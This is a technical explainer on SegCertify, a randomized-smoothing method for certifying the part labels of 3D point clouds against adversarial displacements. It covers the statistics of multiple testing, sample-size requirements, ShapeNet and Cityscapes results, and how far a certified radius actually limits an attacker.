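If the runner-up takes all the remaining votes, $p_B$ = 1 − p and the full formula reduces to the simpler one. If several labels share the remaining votes, the simpler formula gives a smaller radius. With p = 0.6 and a runner-up at 0.2, the full formula gives 0.55σ and the simpler one 0.25σ. SegCertify uses the simpler formula, which gives the same radius as the full one on an object with two parts but can give a smaller radius on an object with six.

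### Two direct extensions that fail

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so it must be estimated from samples. For a single label, Cohen and colleagues use a small batch of noisy copies to guess the winning label and a larger batch to compute a lower confidence bound on its probability. If the bound is above one half, they use it in place of p. Otherwise, they abstain. The bound exceeds p with probability at most α, usually 0.001.

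A finite sample limits the radius even when all n copies agree. The bound is then $\alpha^{1/n}$, which is 0.933 for n = 100 and gives a radius of 1.5σ. A radius of 4σ would need about 100,000 copies.

Fischer and colleagues considered two ways to apply randomized smoothing to segmentation. One treats the entire labelling of the object as a single class. This is mathematically sound, but changing the label of just one of 2,048 points produces a different class. The most common labelling therefore can't appear in more of the noisy copies than the label of its least stable point does. If every point kept its label in 99.9% of copies, independently of the others, the complete labelling would appear in only 13% of them, and the method would abstain.

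The other way certifies each point separately and takes the smallest of the N radii as the object's radius, so one unstable point is again enough to ruin the result. If a point on the seam between wing and fuselage has a winning label with p = 0.51, the radius for the whole airplane at σ = 0.25 is 0.006. If no label at that point reaches a probability of one half, the airplane has no certificate.

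Separate certificates also raise the chance that at least one is wrong. Each of the 2,048 statements may be false with probability 0.001. In general, the probability that at least one is false is limited only by the sum of these risks, which is 2.048 and so rules nothing out. Dividing α by N restores the guarantee but lowers every confidence bound. With 100 copies in full agreement, the bound drops from 0.933 to 0.865 and the largest possible radius from 1.5σ to 1.1σ. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) gives the number of samples required as the reason Fischer and colleagues did not apply smoothing pixel by pixel.

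### SegCertify step by step

SegCertify fixes one radius in advance and determines which points can be certified at that radius. The user chooses a threshold τ of at least one half. SegCertify approximates an idealised model in which p is known exactly. This model labels a point if its most probable label has a probability above τ, and abstains otherwise.

1. Draw n₀ noisy copies of the cloud, run the base model on each, and record the most frequent label of every point as its candidate.
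2. Draw n new copies and count how many of them give point i its candidate label. Call this count $n_i$.
3. For each point, compute a p-value, the probability of seeing at least $n_i$ agreements if the true probability of the candidate were only τ:

$$pv_i = \mathbb{P}\big(\mathrm{Binomial}(n,\tau) \ge n_i\big)$$

4. Correct for the number of tests, with the Bonferroni or Holm method, to decide which p-values are small enough.
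5. Return the candidate label for those points, abstain on the rest, and report the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(τ) for all certified points together.

The two batches must be separate. Suppose a point is labelled wing in half of all noisy copies and fuselage in the other half. Whichever label leads in a batch of 100 copies will have about 54 votes on average, so a test on the same batch would overestimate its support. For the same reason, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, draw separate samples to decide how fine a pixel's label should be.

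One run of the network labels every point in the cloud, so the same n noisy copies can be used to certify all the points. Certifying 2,048 points therefore takes no longer than certifying one, apart from the arithmetic on the p-values.

In a finite sample, the share of agreements has to exceed τ by a margin. With τ = 0.75 and n = 1,000, a single test at α = 0.001 requires 793 agreements. With 2,048 tests, the strictest level is α/2,048, and the requirement rises by 23 to 816. The separate-certificates method needs the same division of α, but its weakest point limits the radius for all points, whereas SegCertify leaves that point out.

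In exchange, every certified point gets the same radius, whether it keeps its label in 99.9% of copies or narrowly passes the test. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) describes the fixed threshold as a more conservative form of smoothing that allows a guarantee for the whole output. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) follows the same procedure for face images, with τ = 0.75, n₀ = 30, n = 100 and α = 0.001.

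### What the joint guarantee covers

With probability at least 1 − α, the majority label of every point that SegCertify certifies has a true probability above τ. By the theorem for one label, each of these points then keeps its majority label under every displacement with a norm below R, so they all keep their labels at once under whichever such displacement the attacker picks. The guarantee does not limit mistaken abstentions, so a procedure that abstained everywhere would satisfy it.

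Fischer and colleagues state their theorem slightly more strongly than their proof supports. According to the printed theorem, the thresholded model returns the same output for x + δ as for x, which would mean that an attacker cannot make it abstain either. But the proof relies on the result of Cohen and colleagues, which guarantees that the winning label's probability stays above one half, not that it stays above τ.

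Suppose a base model has a flat boundary, as in the worst case above, with p = 0.76, τ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. A displacement of 0.008 towards the boundary lowers p to 0.75 and the smoothed model abstains, although the certified radius is 0.17. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can also force frequent abstentions in their prediction procedure from inside the certified radius, and they suggest certifying a margin as a remedy.

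The proof guarantees only that no displacement within R can make the thresholded model return a different label for a certified point. The original label keeps more than half of the votes, so no other label can exceed τ. An attacker can still make the model return no label. Ruling that out for every displacement up to R requires the original p to satisfy Φ⁻¹(p) > 2Φ⁻¹(τ), which raises the required share of noisy copies from 75% to 91% when τ = 0.75, and from 95% to 99.95% when τ = 0.95. The weaker guarantee may be enough for a robot that only acts on labels it receives, but not for one that must always find the handle of a mug.

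### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni method certifies a point if its p-value is at most α/N. The Holm method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and loosens the level as it goes. It compares the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1), and so on up to α/1, and stops at the first one that fails. Take four points with p-values of 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.0004 and 0.2, and α = 0.001:

| p-value | Bonferroni level | Bonferroni result | Holm level | Holm result |
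|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00025 | certified | 0.00025 | certified |
| 0.0003 | 0.00025 | abstain | 0.00033 | certified |
| 0.0004 | 0.00025 | abstain | 0.0005 | certified |
| 0.2 | 0.00025 | abstain | 0.001 | abstain |

Bonferroni certifies one point and Holm three, with the same limit on the chance of error. To see why Holm's looser levels are safe, let m be the number of points whose true probability is τ or less, so certifying any of them would be a mistake. Before its first mistake, Holm has certified at most the other N − m points, so its current level is at most α/m. A mistake therefore requires at least one of the m points to have a p-value of α/m or less. Each does so with probability at most α/m, so the probability of any mistake is at most m · α/m = α.

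This argument adds up probabilities without assuming that the tests are independent. That matters for segmentation because all the points share the same noisy clouds, and the labels of neighbouring points tend to flip together. Lehmann and Romano (2005), in *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate*, treat both Bonferroni and Holm as valid under any dependence between the tests. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) calls Holm strictly better than Bonferroni.

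On real data, Holm's advantage over Bonferroni is small. When Fischer and colleagues switched from Holm to Bonferroni on ShapeNet, the two models trained with σ = 0.25 lost between 0.08 and 0.26 percentage points of certified accuracy. The loss is small partly because, with n = 1,000 and τ = 0.75, the choice of method can affect only points with between 793 and 815 agreements. Holm's significance level also loosens substantially only if nearly all points pass. If a third fail, the level is only three times looser when the procedure stops. The largest loss that Fischer and colleagues found was 1.25 percentage points, on street images with a network that averages over several image scales. Holm is still worth using because it takes only about 0.1 seconds per image.

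### How many noisy copies a threshold needs

High thresholds give larger radii but need more samples, even for a base model that never changes its mind. If all n copies agree, the p-value is τⁿ. The first test, at level α/N, therefore requires

$$\tau^n \le \frac{\alpha}{N}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln(N/\alpha)}{\ln(1/\tau)}$$

For α = 0.001 the smallest possible numbers are:

| Threshold τ | Radius | n for one label | n for 2,048 points | n for an image of 1,024 × 2,048 pixels |
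|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.67σ | 25 | 51 | 75 |
| 0.95 | 1.64σ | 135 | 284 | 419 |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 688 | 1,446 | 2,136 |

With fewer copies than this, SegCertify abstains on every point, however good the network is. The number of labels has a modest effect because n grows only with its logarithm. Going from one label to 2,048 roughly doubles n, and going from 2,048 to two million increases it by less than 50%. The threshold has a much larger effect, and raising it from 0.75 to 0.99 multiplies n by 28.

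An experiment on street images confirms the calculation. With n = 300 and images of two million pixels, the formula rules out any certificate for τ above 0.931. Fischer and colleagues found that certified accuracy declined slowly up to τ = 0.92 and then dropped suddenly.

These minimum numbers are enough only if every copy agrees. At n = 1,446 and τ = 0.99, a single copy with a different label can prevent a point from being certified if the Holm correction has not yet loosened the significance level. Fischer and colleagues therefore used 10,000 copies on ShapeNet for thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. Even then, about 9,945 copies must agree for a point to pass the strictest test at τ = 0.99, so its true probability has to be closer to 99.5% than to 99%.

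A fixed n is also inefficient. Some points are clear after 60 copies, while others are still undecided after 1,000. The user can't then just draw more copies and repeat the test, because the first test has already used up the allowed risk α. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) replaces the single test with a confidence sequence, a bound that stays valid however often the user checks it. With this method, deciding whether an image classifier was robust at a radius of 0.5 took 531 copies on average, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method and 100,000 in standard practice.

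SegCertify also tests a fixed radius, so the idea should carry over. The saving would probably be smaller, because all points share the same copies and sampling would have to continue until the slowest point is decided or the user gives up on it.

### The toy experiment

Fischer and colleagues compared the methods on artificial data with known labels, using a simulated base model in place of a network. The model assigned one of two classes to each of 100 components. It was wrong with probability γ on 99 components and with probability 5γ on the last, the "bad component". They raised γ from 0 to 0.1 and ran every method with n₀ = n = 100 and α = 0.001. SegCertify used τ = 0.75, so an ideal procedure would certify all 100 components up to γ = 0.05 and 99 beyond that.

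Treating the labelling as one class failed almost as soon as γ was above zero. Using separate certificates worked until the bad component's accuracy, 1 − 5γ, came too close to one half, and then lost all 100 certificates at once. SegCertify lost certificates gradually as γ rose. With n₀ = n = 1,000, SegCertify certified nearly everything over the whole range, while separate certificates still failed, but at a higher γ.

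For the 99 ordinary components, the test on the second batch of copies is a much more likely cause of SegCertify's losses at n = 100 than wrong guesses from the first batch. At the strictest level, 0.001/100, a component needs 93 agreements out of 100 to pass the test, and at γ = 0.1 only about one in five does. Fischer and colleagues attribute most of the losses to wrong guesses, but that can't be right for these components. Even at γ = 0.1, a wrong guess would require about half of 100 copies to be wrong when the expected number is 10, which practically never happens. Their experiment couldn't separate the two explanations because it raised n₀ and n together. The difference matters to a user with a fixed amount of computation, because it means extra copies should go into the test rather than the guess.

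Requiring 93 agreements is slightly wasteful because agreements are counted in whole numbers. The p-value is 0.000012 with 92 agreements, just above the allowed 0.00001, and 0.000003 with 93, so most of the permitted risk goes unused. Voráček removes this slack from confidence intervals by adding a random draw that sometimes accepts the borderline count, and a binomial test could do the same.

### Tolerating a few false certificates

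A user who cares about the overall shape of a segmentation may accept a handful of false certificates among 2,048. Lehmann and Romano show how to limit the probability of k or more false rejections, in place of the probability of even one. The simplest version raises the Bonferroni level from α/N to kα/N. The expected number of false certificates is then at most kα, and by Markov's inequality the probability of k or more is at most α. They also give a Holm-like version, which compares the i-th smallest p-value with

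$$\alpha_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{k\alpha}{N} & i \le k \\[2ex] \dfrac{k\alpha}{N+k-i} & i > k \end{cases}$$

and prove that nobody can raise any of these levels from i = k onwards without breaking the guarantee for some dependence between the tests.

Fischer and colleagues added this option to SegCertify and tried it on the toy data. With a million components, allowing a single error greatly increased the number of certificates, and allowing 0.1% or 1% of errors increased it further. The gain would be smaller for a ShapeNet object. If the user tolerates up to 20 false certificates, about 1% of the points, the minimum n falls by about a fifth, from 51 to 40 at τ = 0.75 and from 1,446 to 1,144 at τ = 0.99.

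The drawback is that nobody knows which certificates are false. If they all fall on the ten points of a mug's handle, the guarantee is of little use to a robot that has to grasp the handle. An even looser option limits the expected proportion of false certificates, known as the false discovery rate. Fischer and colleagues do not pursue it because they consider it a departure from certified robustness.

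### What the proof assumes

The theorem holds for any base model architecture, even if the model is random. Fischer and colleagues take advantage of this by averaging three runs of the network for each noisy copy.

Each call to the model must be independent of earlier calls. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the example of a model that returns one label for its first million calls and another label afterwards. Any test would falsely certify the first label with great confidence. A more realistic mistake would be to leave the network in training mode, where batch normalization makes the labels of one copy depend on the other copies in the batch.

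The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Voráček and Hein built a base model that exploits the rounding. It subtracts a fixed number a from the input, adds a back, and checks whether the result equals the input. In exact arithmetic it always does. In floating-point arithmetic, the check succeeds for numbers produced by adding noise to a but often fails for others, so the model can distinguish noisy copies of a from noisy copies of other inputs. With a = 210/255 and σ = 0.5, all 100,000 noisy copies of a passed, and the standard calculation gave a certified radius of 1.26. At 0, which is about 0.8 away and therefore within that radius, 46% of noisy copies passed and the majority label was different.

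Someone has to design such a model on purpose. On the ordinary image classifiers that Voráček and Hein tested, a corrected procedure gave almost the same certificates as the usual one. The main risk is therefore that a dishonest vendor could fake a certificate. Their correction adds almost no computation for images, because pixel values are already rounded to 256 levels. Since point coordinates aren't rounded this way, a certifier would presumably have to round them to a grid first.

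The guarantee covers only the numbers that receive noise. Fischer and colleagues add noise to the coordinates but not to the surface normals, so their certificates for networks that use normals assume that an attacker leaves the normals alone. They add the noise after scaling the cloud, so R measures displacements in the scaled cloud. To certify against other kinds of attack, one can change SegCertify's noise and radius formula but keep its statistical steps, as they did for rotations.

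The value of p has to be measured experimentally, because no theorem predicts how often a network will keep a label under noise. Whether the label is correct also has to be tested, since a certified label can be wrong. Cohen and colleagues note that in high dimensions noisy inputs almost never resemble clean ones, so training only on clean data doesn't teach a network to label noisy inputs consistently. They therefore add noise with the same σ during training, as do Fischer and colleagues. This training can help only to a limited extent with point clouds, because at σ = 0.25 a typical shift in each coordinate is a quarter of the distance from the object's centre to its furthest point, which is enough to move a point from the seat of a chair into one of its legs.

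## Certified accuracy measured on ShapeNet

In a single experiment on 100 ShapeNet objects, Fischer and colleagues measured how many points SegCertify could guarantee were labeled correctly. At a radius of 0.17, it guaranteed 62% of points when the network received only coordinates, and 78% when the network also received surface normals that the attacker could not alter. At a radius of 0.58, these figures fell to 20% and 39%. Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment since.

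### The experiment

Fischer and colleagues trained four PointNet++ networks, two with normals and two without. They added Gaussian noise to the coordinates during training, with σ = 0.25 or σ = 0.5, and otherwise left the training procedure unchanged. They then ran SegCertify on every 28th test object, each with 2,048 points, and added noise only to the points' positions. SegCertify labels a point only if the share of noisy copies that agree on its label exceeds the threshold τ.

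The candidate labels for each object came from 100 noisy copies. They were then tested on a further 1,000 copies at thresholds τ of 0.75 and 0.85, and on 10,000 at 0.95 and 0.99. The allowed risk α was 0.001 per object. Results below are percentages of all points, and the radii are given by R = σΦ⁻¹(τ).

| σ | τ | R | No normals: correct | No normals: abstained | No normals: wrong | Normals: correct | Normals: abstained | Normals: wrong |
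|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 62 | 32 | 6 | 78 | 16 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 52 | 44 | 4 | 71 | 25 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 41 | 56 | 3 | 62 | 35 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 20 | 78 | 2 | 39 | 60 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 47 | 44 | 9 | 67 | 21 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 41 | 54 | 5 | 61 | 30 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 30 | 67 | 3 | 53 | 41 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.16 | 11 | 87 | 2 | 37 | 60 | 3 |

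The "wrong" columns give the percentage of points certified with an incorrect label. Each value is 100 minus the other two percentages, so rounding can shift it by one percentage point.

### Where the accuracy goes

An ordinary PointNet++ without normals labels 90% of the points in these objects correctly. Training with noise at σ = 0.25 lowers this to 81%, and certification at R = 0.17 lowers it further to 62%.

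The smoothed model abstains on 32% of points. The base model mislabels 19% of points, but only 6% receive a wrong certified label, so on balance abstention removed about 13 percentage points of errors along with 19 of correct labels. Of the points that still receive a label, 91% are correct, about the same as for the ordinary network on all points. Without normals, this share stays between 91% and 93% at every threshold, so a stricter threshold makes the model abstain more often but barely improves its accuracy on the points it labels. With normals, the share rises from 93% to about 97% as the threshold gets stricter.

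For the 6% with wrong labels, the guarantee is a disadvantage, because no displacement within R can make the model return the right label.

The certificate for the 62% of points rules out changed labels but not forced abstentions. Ruling out abstentions as well takes 91% agreement at R = 0.17 and τ = 0.75. In the table, 41% of points are correct with agreement above 95%, and 52% with agreement above 85%, so the stronger guarantee covers between 41% and 52% of points, or between 62% and 71% with normals. Alternatively, the user could certify at 0.75 but let the deployed model answer whenever a label gets more than half the votes. The full 62% would then keep their correct labels, apart from sampling error, but the model would also return labels that no certificate covers.

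### Choosing the noise level

At a given threshold τ, doubling σ doubles the radius and lowers certified accuracy, so the two noise levels should be compared at similar radii. Without normals, σ = 0.25 with τ = 0.95 certifies 41% of points at R = 0.41. Using σ = 0.5 with τ = 0.85 certifies the same share at R = 0.52 with a tenth as many test copies, but it also produces more wrong certified labels (5% instead of 3% without normals, and 9% instead of 3% with normals).

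By interpolation between the measured radii, the two noise levels perform equally well at about R = 0.34, with or without normals. The lower noise level is better below that radius and the higher one above it. This suggests that an even lower σ might certify more points at R = 0.17. Setting σ = 0.1 and τ = 0.95 gives a similar radius, 0.16, but Fischer and colleagues tested no σ below 0.25 on ShapeNet.

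Results on object classification also suggest that lower noise is worth trying. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) applies Gaussian smoothing to PointNet on ModelNet40, a set of CAD models in 40 categories. The smoothed classifier's accuracy on clean objects is 88% at σ = 0.05 and 75.5% at σ = 0.25.

The noise used in training should match the noise used in the vote. When Fischer and colleagues smoothed the network trained at σ = 0.5 with noise of only 0.25, it certified 57% of points at R = 0.17, while the matched network certified 62%. It also certified wrong labels for 20% of points, compared with 6% for the matched network. The mismatched network's answers were consistent under the milder noise, but many of them were wrong.

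### Why street images do better

Fischer and colleagues ran the same algorithm on Cityscapes, which contains street scenes of 1,024 × 2,048 pixels, and Pascal Context, which contains general photographs with 59 classes. The table compares accuracy at σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, with the images at full scale.

| Data | Ordinary network | Base model trained with noise | Certified at R = 0.17 | Abstained |
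|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeNet, no normals | 90% | 81% | 62% | 32% |
| ShapeNet, normals | 91% | 86% | 78% | 16% |
| Cityscapes | 97% | 91% | 88% | 11% |
| Pascal Context | 77% | 53% | 55% | 22% |

On images, most of the loss comes from training with noise. Certification costs only 3 percentage points on Cityscapes, and on Pascal Context the vote corrects enough errors to gain 2. On ShapeNet without normals, certification costs twice as much as noise training. (The radius is the same in every row, but it measures pixel values in images and distances in point clouds, so it does not stand for equal protection.)

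Fischer and colleagues attribute the difference to label fluctuation, meaning that noise can move a point, unlike a pixel, onto another part of the object. With σ = 0.25 on each of the three coordinates, a point typically moves about 0.43 (0.25 × √3) on an object whose furthest point is at distance 1 from the centre.

A simple model shows how much this costs. Suppose the seat and legs of a chair meet at a flat boundary, and a network labels each noisy point by the side on which it lands. A seat point at distance d from the boundary stays on the seat side with probability Φ(d/σ). SegCertify can certify it only if

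$$\Phi(d/\sigma) > \tau, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad d > \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau) = R$$

The model therefore abstains on every point within R of the boundary, whatever the noise level. At R = 0.17 these points form a strip on either side of each boundary, but at R = 0.58 they cover much of the object. Better training can't recover them while the network relies on a point's position alone, because an attacker allowed a perturbation of size R can push any one of them across the boundary. Real networks can do somewhat better because they also take the other points as input and learn which parts are large.

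Noise also destroys the local shape that PointNet++ relies on. Neighbouring points receive independent noise, so their relative positions typically change by about 0.61. The network's first grouping radius is only 0.2, so few of the points in each of these first groups were neighbours on the clean object.

Shrinking an image averages adjacent pixels, which cancels some of the noise. When Fischer and colleagues halved the length and width of Cityscapes images before running the network, certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 rose from 34% to 86%. Averaging neighboring points in a point cloud is harder because the noise obscures which points were adjacent.

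Cityscapes needed only 100 test copies at τ = 0.75 because its pixel labels are much more stable than ShapeNet's point labels. With two million pixels to test, a pixel passes only if about 97 or 98 of the 100 copies agree on its label, and 89% of pixels passed. On ShapeNet without normals, only 44% of points passed the test for 95% agreement. Certified accuracy on ShapeNet therefore declines steadily as the threshold rises, while on Cityscapes it hardly changes until the threshold is too high to certify with the number of copies used.

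Using more copies would recover few of the points left unlabelled. With 1,000 copies, a point needs about 80% agreement to pass the 75% threshold. Knowing the probabilities exactly would therefore add only the points between 75% and 80%, perhaps 5% of the total, judging by how the labelled share falls between thresholds. The remaining abstentions come from the base model.

### The assumption about surface normals

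Including surface normals in the input raises an ordinary network's accuracy only from 90% to 91%, but it raises certified accuracy by 16 to 26 percentage points, depending on the noise level and threshold. This is probably because Fischer and colleagues add no noise to the normals. A point from a table top may land among the legs in a noisy copy, but its normal still points straight up, which helps the network identify which part the point came from.

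The assumption that an attacker leaves the normals alone is reasonable when they come from a trusted CAD model. But a scanner usually provides positions, and software estimates the normals from them. *GeoNet* (2019) compares several ways of estimating normals on ShapeNet, including principal component analysis, which fits a plane to each point's neighbours. It finds that PointNet++ estimates usually fail where the surface is complex or strongly curved, and parts often meet in such places.

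If software estimates the normals from the points, an attacker who moves the points also changes the normals. For two neighbouring points 0.05 apart on a flat surface, raising one by 0.01 and lowering the other by 0.01 tilts the line between them by about 22°, with an ℓ2 perturbation of only 0.014. Estimating normals from more neighbours reduces the effect but does not remove it. The radius in the table is therefore not guaranteed if the certifier computes normals once from the received cloud and reuses them in all noisy copies, because the proof assumes that the attack leaves the normals unchanged.

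Fischer and colleagues did not test two sound alternatives. The first is to treat normal estimation as part of the base model and recompute the normals for every noisy copy. The theorem then applies in full, but normals estimated from points scattered by 0.43 would carry little information, so accuracy would probably be close to the figures without normals. The second is to add noise to the normals as well and certify a joint perturbation budget for points and normals.

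For scanned objects, the 62% is therefore the safer figure to quote. In their conference slides, Fischer and colleagues report 71% certified accuracy with normals at a radius of 0.26, with 25% abstention. The corresponding figure without normals is 52%.

### Running time

Certifying one object took about 54 seconds with 1,000 test copies and 497 seconds with 10,000, on a single Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Labelling it once with the base model took 0.57 seconds. Almost all the certification time goes into running the network, three times for each noisy copy. The total is 3,300 runs per object with 1,000 test copies and 30,300 with 10,000.

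At these speeds, the full test set of 2,874 objects would take about 44 hours with 1,000 copies and more than 16 days with 10,000, for each network and threshold. Newer hardware would reduce these times but not the number of runs.

SegCertify predicts and certifies in one procedure, so a user also has to repeat this computation for every new object. Fischer and colleagues suggest using fewer copies and a larger α for faster predictions. On ShapeNet, many points would lose their labels with fewer copies. With 100 test copies, 94 or 95 would have to agree on a point's label for it to pass even the 75% threshold, and fewer than half of the points have that much agreement without normals.

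Methods that do not sample can be much faster. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* reports certificates fast enough for real-time use, but its results are for images. It uses networks built to limit how much their outputs can change when the input changes.

### What Fischer and colleagues did not measure

The experiment reports accuracy but not intersection over union (IoU), the usual metric for part segmentation, so the 62% can't be compared with the usual scores for PointNet++, such as the mIoU of 84.2 in *Recovering Black-Box Point Cloud Models from Pose Shifts via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026). The certified mIoU can't be inferred from the accuracy either, since on Cityscapes at full scale, certification lowered accuracy from 91% to 88% but raised mIoU from 0.57 to 0.59.

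On ShapeNet, the omission could hide a failure to certify entire parts. Suppose the model certifies the 90 body points of a mug correctly and abstains on all 10 handle points. Certified accuracy is 90%, but the IoU is 1 for the body and 0 for the handle, so the mIoU is 0.5. Under the seam model, small and thin parts are likely to be affected most, because all of their points lie close to a boundary.

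A useless model can score well on certified accuracy alone. The network is given the object's category, so it could always predict that category's most common part. Moving the points would never change its predictions, so its certified accuracy would be the same at every radius. On the mug it would be 90%. No category has more than six parts, so this strategy would score at least 17% on average, and probably much more because many objects have one dominant part. Even 17% exceeds the 11% that the network without normals achieves at R = 1.16. Fischer and colleagues do not report this baseline, which would be a useful check on the other results too.

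The results are not broken down by category or part. If the sample of 100 objects has the same mix as the full data set, it contains about 31 tables and 22 chairs, and probably no more than one rocket or cap, so little can be inferred from the averages about rare categories. The small sample also limits the precision of the overall figures. For instance, if certified accuracy has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across objects, the average has a standard error of 2.5 points.

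The paper reports no attack on the smoothed ShapeNet models, so it is unknown how many of the 32% of points without a certificate are actually vulnerable. In its demonstration on street images, an attack of ℓ2 size 0.16 ruins an ordinary network's segmentation, while the smoothed model's certified labels hold at a radius of 0.17.

### No later ShapeNet results for the same threat model

No paper from 2022 to 2026 appears to report certified part labels on ShapeNet under an ℓ2 limit on displacements. Researchers have extended SegCertify but tested their extensions on images. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) denoises each noisy copy of the image before the network labels it, and Anani and colleagues replace some abstentions with coarser labels. The other certificates for ShapeNet parts, by Lorenz and colleagues and in *TPC* (2022), cover rotations and other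 deformations.

Later ℓ2 certificates for point clouds cover classification, where a whole object gets one label. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022), *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* and *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) all use ModelNet40. Zhou, Wang and Chen describe their method as the first certificate for point clouds under continuous ℓ2 perturbations, but SegCertify appeared four years earlier.

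Zhou and colleagues also report that randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5 certifies no ModelNet40 object beyond a radius of 0.02. They conclude that Gaussian noise disrupts the geometry and so breaks the conditions for certification. But the smoothing theorem sets no conditions on geometry, and *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* certifies objects from the same data set at radii of up to 0.8 with σ no higher than 0.25. The smoothing baseline could have failed because it was not trained on noisy objects; Zhou and colleagues do not mention such training.

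The paper's own method divides the cloud into 32 overlapping sub-clouds, has a classifier label each one, and takes a vote among the labels. It certifies objects up to a radius of about 0.12, but the theorem behind that figure is doubtful. The radius depends on how firmly points belong to their sub-clouds, not on the classifier. A classifier that reacts to tiny movements could change its votes even if every point stayed in the same sub-cloud, so the theorem as stated can't hold for every classifier.

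## What a certified radius allows an attacker to do

SegCertify's radius R limits the combined displacement of all the points in an object. At R = 0.17, an attacker can move one point visibly out of place or shift every point by an amount too small to see. Rotating the object by one degree exceeds this radius, even though it leaves the shape unchanged.

### From a radius to points and distances

If an attacker moves k points by a distance η each, the combined displacement has an ℓ2 norm of η√k. The certificate therefore covers

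$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{R^2}{\eta^2} \right\rfloor$$

moved points. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *PointCert*, use this conversion to compare randomized smoothing with certificates that count points. The table applies it to four of the radii that Fischer and colleagues measured on ShapeNet. The results are plain arithmetic from the unrounded radii and come from neither paper.

| R (limit for a single point) | Limit if all 2,048 points move equally | Points that may move 0.05 | Points that may move 0.1 |
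|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.0037 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.41 | 0.0091 | 67 | 16 |
| 0.58 | 0.013 | 135 | 33 |
| 1.16 | 0.026 | 541 | 135 |

For a chair whose furthest point is 60 cm from its centre, R = 0.17 lets the attacker move one point by 10 cm, eleven points by 3 cm each, or every point by about 2 mm. The attacker chooses which points to move and in which directions.

If an attack can shift every coordinate by up to ε, R = 0.17 covers it only up to ε = 0.002, about a fifth of the common setting of 0.01. Sampling four times as many points from an object halves the ε that a fixed R covers.

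Zhang and colleagues use a far larger η because their threat model lets a modified point move anywhere. They set η to the largest distance between any two positions in the space, which is 2√3, or about 3.46, for the object data set ModelNet40. A certificate then needs a radius of at least 3.46 to cover even one modified point. That is almost 14σ at their setting of σ = 0.25, but 100,000 noisy copies can certify only about 4σ. In their comparison, randomized smoothing has a certified accuracy of zero against 50 modified points. The conversion guarantees this result for any network, so the result doesn't measure how well smoothing handles small movements.

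### The size of published attacks

Very few studies have attacked part labels on ShapeNet, so the closest comparison is with attacks on object classifiers. *Less Is More* lists the average ℓ2 size of several attacks on ModelNet40 objects with 1,024 points. If these objects were scaled to the unit sphere, as is usual for ModelNet40, the sizes are in the same units as R.

Against an undefended PointNet, the paper's attack always succeeded, with an average perturbation size of 0.52 spread over 34 points. When limited to two points, it succeeded on 88% of objects with an average size of 0.45. On ScanObjectNN, a set of scanned objects, it succeeded on 89% with two points and an average size of 0.21. The SI-Adv attack, which moves nearly all the points, needed a size of 0.78 on ModelNet40.

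A radius of 0.17 is about a third of what the 34-point attack used, and a radius of 0.58 would cover the average case. But attacks succeed on some objects with much smaller changes. For example, Sun and colleagues broke GvG-PointNet++ with a budget of 0.16.

Attacks that move every point are harder to certify against on ShapeNet because its clouds have more points. SI-Adv's perturbation norm of 0.78 is about 0.024 per point. Moving 2,048 points by the same amount gives a norm of 1.10. This is close to the largest radius in the table, at which SegCertify certified only 11% of points correctly without surface normals. These sizes are only a rough guide because none of the attacks targets a smoothed segmentation model.

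### Attacks before the object is scaled

R measures displacements in the scaled cloud, so it does not directly limit an attacker who tampers with the object or the scan before scaling. Such an attacker can use the scaling step to move every point at once.

Suppose the attacker pushes the furthest point out by 10%. The scaling step then divides all coordinates by 1.1. This returns the furthest point to distance 1 and pulls every other point about 9% closer to the centre. If the root-mean-square distance of the points from the centre is 0.5, the combined shift is

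$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{1.1}\right) \times 0.5 \times \sqrt{2048} \approx 2.1$$

The attacker moved one point by 0.1, which looks well within R = 0.17, but the cloud that reaches the network has moved by twelve times that radius, more than any radius in the ShapeNet experiment. Pushing the furthest point out by less than 1% is enough to move the network's input by 0.17. The assumed distance of 0.5 is probably low. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* gives an average norm of 19.17 for ModelNet40 clouds, which is a root-mean-square distance of 0.60 over 1,024 points.

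Shrinking an object by 9% may be harmless by itself, since many networks are trained on randomly rescaled objects. But the certificate no longer applies, so it cannot rule out harm from the shrinking or from other changes the attacker combines with it.

A much smaller guarantee does survive the scaling. Let ρ be the norm of the attacker's displacement before scaling, measured in units of the distance from the clean object's centre to its furthest point. The attack changes that furthest distance by at most ρ, so the scaled cloud x moves by at most

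$$\frac{\rho\,(1 + \|x\|_2)}{1 - \rho}$$

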